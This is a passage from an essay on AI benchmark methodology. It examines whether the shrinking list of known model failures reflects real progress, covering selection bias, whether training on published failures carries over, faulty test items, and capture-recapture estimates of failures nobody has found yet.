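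Suppose model A fails 200 of 1,000 everyday tasks, and a tester turns those 200 into a benchmark. Model A scores 0% on it. Model B also fails 200 of the 1,000 tasks, but only 100 of them are on the benchmark, so it scores 50%. This looks like a large improvement, but model B has as many failures as model A, because it also fails 100 tasks that model A passed and the benchmark leaves out.

Tables of record scores exaggerate progress further, because a record can't fall. In the simulated walk around invisible walls, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 3%. A table of records would show 15% after both releases.

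But selection can explain a rise to 50% much more easily than a rise to nearly 100%. For model B to score 97% on the benchmark without being better overall, its failures would have to be almost entirely different from model A's, which is unlikely when models learn from similar data in similar ways. Scores have also risen on tests that weren't built from models' failures. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from research on people, and GPT-5 scored 57% compared with GPT-4's 27%. Models have therefore improved, though a benchmark made of old failures exaggerates the improvement.

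### Whether a fix carries over

Once a failure is published, developers can also train their models on similar questions. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had no version without this training for comparison, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the model's 75.7% score was due to the training.

Training a model on its failures is fair, since people also practise what they get wrong, but it doesn't always fix the problem. When Chen and colleagues trained a small model on 1,400 puzzles like those in *BabyVision*, its score rose by less than five points. The argument about the set of failures depends on whether a model that learns to solve a published failure can also solve similar tasks its developers haven't seen.

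The most useful evidence comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, well ahead of the roughly 20% for Anthropic's Fable models, but its 43.4 on Witness was statistically level with Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

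Results from two of Ning's games suggest why. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game, which had familiar mechanics, before it made a move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on another, which combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same general type. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model to explore and plan in such games without using the test items. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, and its training data can't be determined from the Witness results.

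Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. He pointed out that Opus 5 had still improved on Witness as a whole. Ning later agreed that the model had made broader gains, but said they were much smaller.

The difference in size is hard to interpret because ARC-AGI-3's scoring magnifies improvements in efficiency. A model that cuts its moves from four times the human baseline to twice raises its score on a level from about 6% to 25%. Unless Witness uses a similar formula, the same improvement in play would look smaller there. Ning's results are good evidence that some of the improvement carried over, but they can't show how much.

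The Decoder also reports that Ning thinks models could progress in puzzle games as they did in programming, as researchers keep adding awkward cases. In programming, models first mastered HumanEval, an early set of coding problems, then did well in frequently updated contests, and now work as coding agents. If he is right, narrow fixes will eventually add up to a broad ability, and the optimists' argument will hold, but over a longer period.

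Li and colleagues' set of paired questions is the closest thing to a re-test for everyday reasoning. About five months after the car-wash question spread, models still chose wrongly on 27% of the questions most like it. Some of those models were older than the car-wash question, so the result doesn't show how well a deliberate fix carries over to similar questions. A better study would take failures published in 2024, write new versions that people find equally easy, and give both versions to models released before and after the failures were published. No one appears to have done this for a broad range of tasks.

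### Failures caused by the test

Sometimes a model fails because the question or the scoring is wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix problems in real software and automatic checks decide whether the fixes work. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set. In at least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole set), the checks rejected correct solutions, so a good programmer could have failed them too. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could have raised their scores.

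Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Part of the rise from 5% to 97.6% could therefore come from better questions. But even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had errors and the early model had answered all of those correctly, its true score would have been only about 47%, so most of the gain would remain.

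The test set-up can also cause failures. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with two memory settings. Its earlier low score had puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved long-standing mathematics problems and beaten the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. That contrast alone was weak evidence of a fault in the set-up, since models often do well on hard tasks and badly on easy ones.

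Some of the listed failures came from faulty tests, so the true set was smaller than it looked, which partly supports the optimists. But faulty tests also weaken the optimists' evidence, because correcting a question removes a failure from the list even if no model has improved.

### Estimating the failures nobody has found

Even if every published failure were real and every fix carried over, the list could get shorter only because the remaining failures are harder to find. Ecologists, who can't count every fish in a lake, estimate the total by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing how many fish in a second catch have marks. Testers could estimate the total number of failures in a similar way, by seeing how many failures found in one search turn up again in a second.

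Suppose Ana and Ben search separately for easy tasks that a model fails. Ana finds 40, Ben finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Ana has found 12 of Ben's 30, or 40%. If she has also found 40% of all the failures, her 40 finds imply a total of about 100:

estimated total = (Ana's finds × Ben's finds) ÷ shared finds = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

Together they have listed 58 different failures, so about 42 remain unfound.

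Ana and Ben repeat the search on the next model. Ana finds 20 failures, Ben finds 15, and only 2 are on both lists. Their combined list has shrunk from 58 failures to 33, but the estimated total is now (20 × 15) ÷ 2 = 150, with about 117 still unfound. The small overlap suggests that each tester has found only a small part of the set.

An estimate based on two shared finds is very rough. Three shared finds would give 100 failures, and one would give 300. A standard correction for small samples, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, gives about 97 failures for the first model and 111 for the second, so the set may hardly have changed.

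The method also assumes the searches are independent, so that Ben is just as likely to find a failure Ana found as one she missed. If both start from the same famous puzzles, their finds will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If Ana tests only pictures and Ben tests only text, their finds will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. They also have to agree on what counts as the same failure. Advising someone to walk to the car wash and advising them to walk to have new tyres put on could count as one failure or two.

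The first kind of bias is likely even if Ana and Ben never speak, because some failures are easier to notice than others. Suppose a model has 450 failures, and each tester has an 80% chance of finding each of the 50 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 400 obscure ones. On average, each tester finds 80 failures, 36 of which the other also finds, so the estimate is only 178.

Suppose the next model fixes all 50 obvious failures and nothing else. Each tester finds 40 failures, and both find 4 of the same ones, so the estimate is 400. The true number has fallen from 450 to 400, but the estimate has more than doubled because the obvious failures that made it too low are gone.

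Ana and Ben's figure could therefore have risen from 100 to 150 while the set was shrinking. Several testers with different methods would give a better estimate than two, since researchers could see which failures almost everyone finds and which only one person finds. Even a good count wouldn't measure how much the failures matter, because a model could have more kinds of failure than its predecessor and still make fewer mistakes in a typical day's use.

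### How hard it is to write a new failure

Chollet's criterion avoids much of the trouble with old lists because it concerns tasks not yet written. He applied it to o3 in December 2024. Even with a very large amount of computation, the preview version failed about 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and he counted its failures on some very easy tasks as evidence that it wasn't AGI. ARC Prize also had a second set of puzzles nearly ready and expected o3 to score under 30% on it. The version OpenAI later released scored 3%.

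By September 2026, it was less clear whether the set of failures was shrinking. ARC Prize was considering open-ended innovation and self-improving AI as subjects for its next tests, and most people would not find these easy either. This may mean that simple puzzles and games that models fail are getting harder to find, or only that the foundation's interests have changed. Li and colleagues, however, had no trouble writing questions about errands that people answered well and most models answered worse.

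Taken literally, the criterion is also too strict. Four-year-olds can be better than adults at working out that a machine needs a combination of objects to switch on, so some tasks are easy for young children and hard for adults. Yet adults still count as generally intelligent. A model could likewise keep a few odd failures and still be about as broadly capable as a person.

A more practical measure is how much work it takes to find a failure. In mid-2025, Marcus needed less than an hour to find half a dozen clear failures in ChatGPT 4o, and he thinks finding them will be much harder once AGI arrives. He predicted they will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. To test this fairly, researchers would have to decide beforehand how many hours of searching count as easy. They could then give each new model to a fresh group of testers for the same length of time and count only its failures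 on tasks that most people in a separate sample got right.
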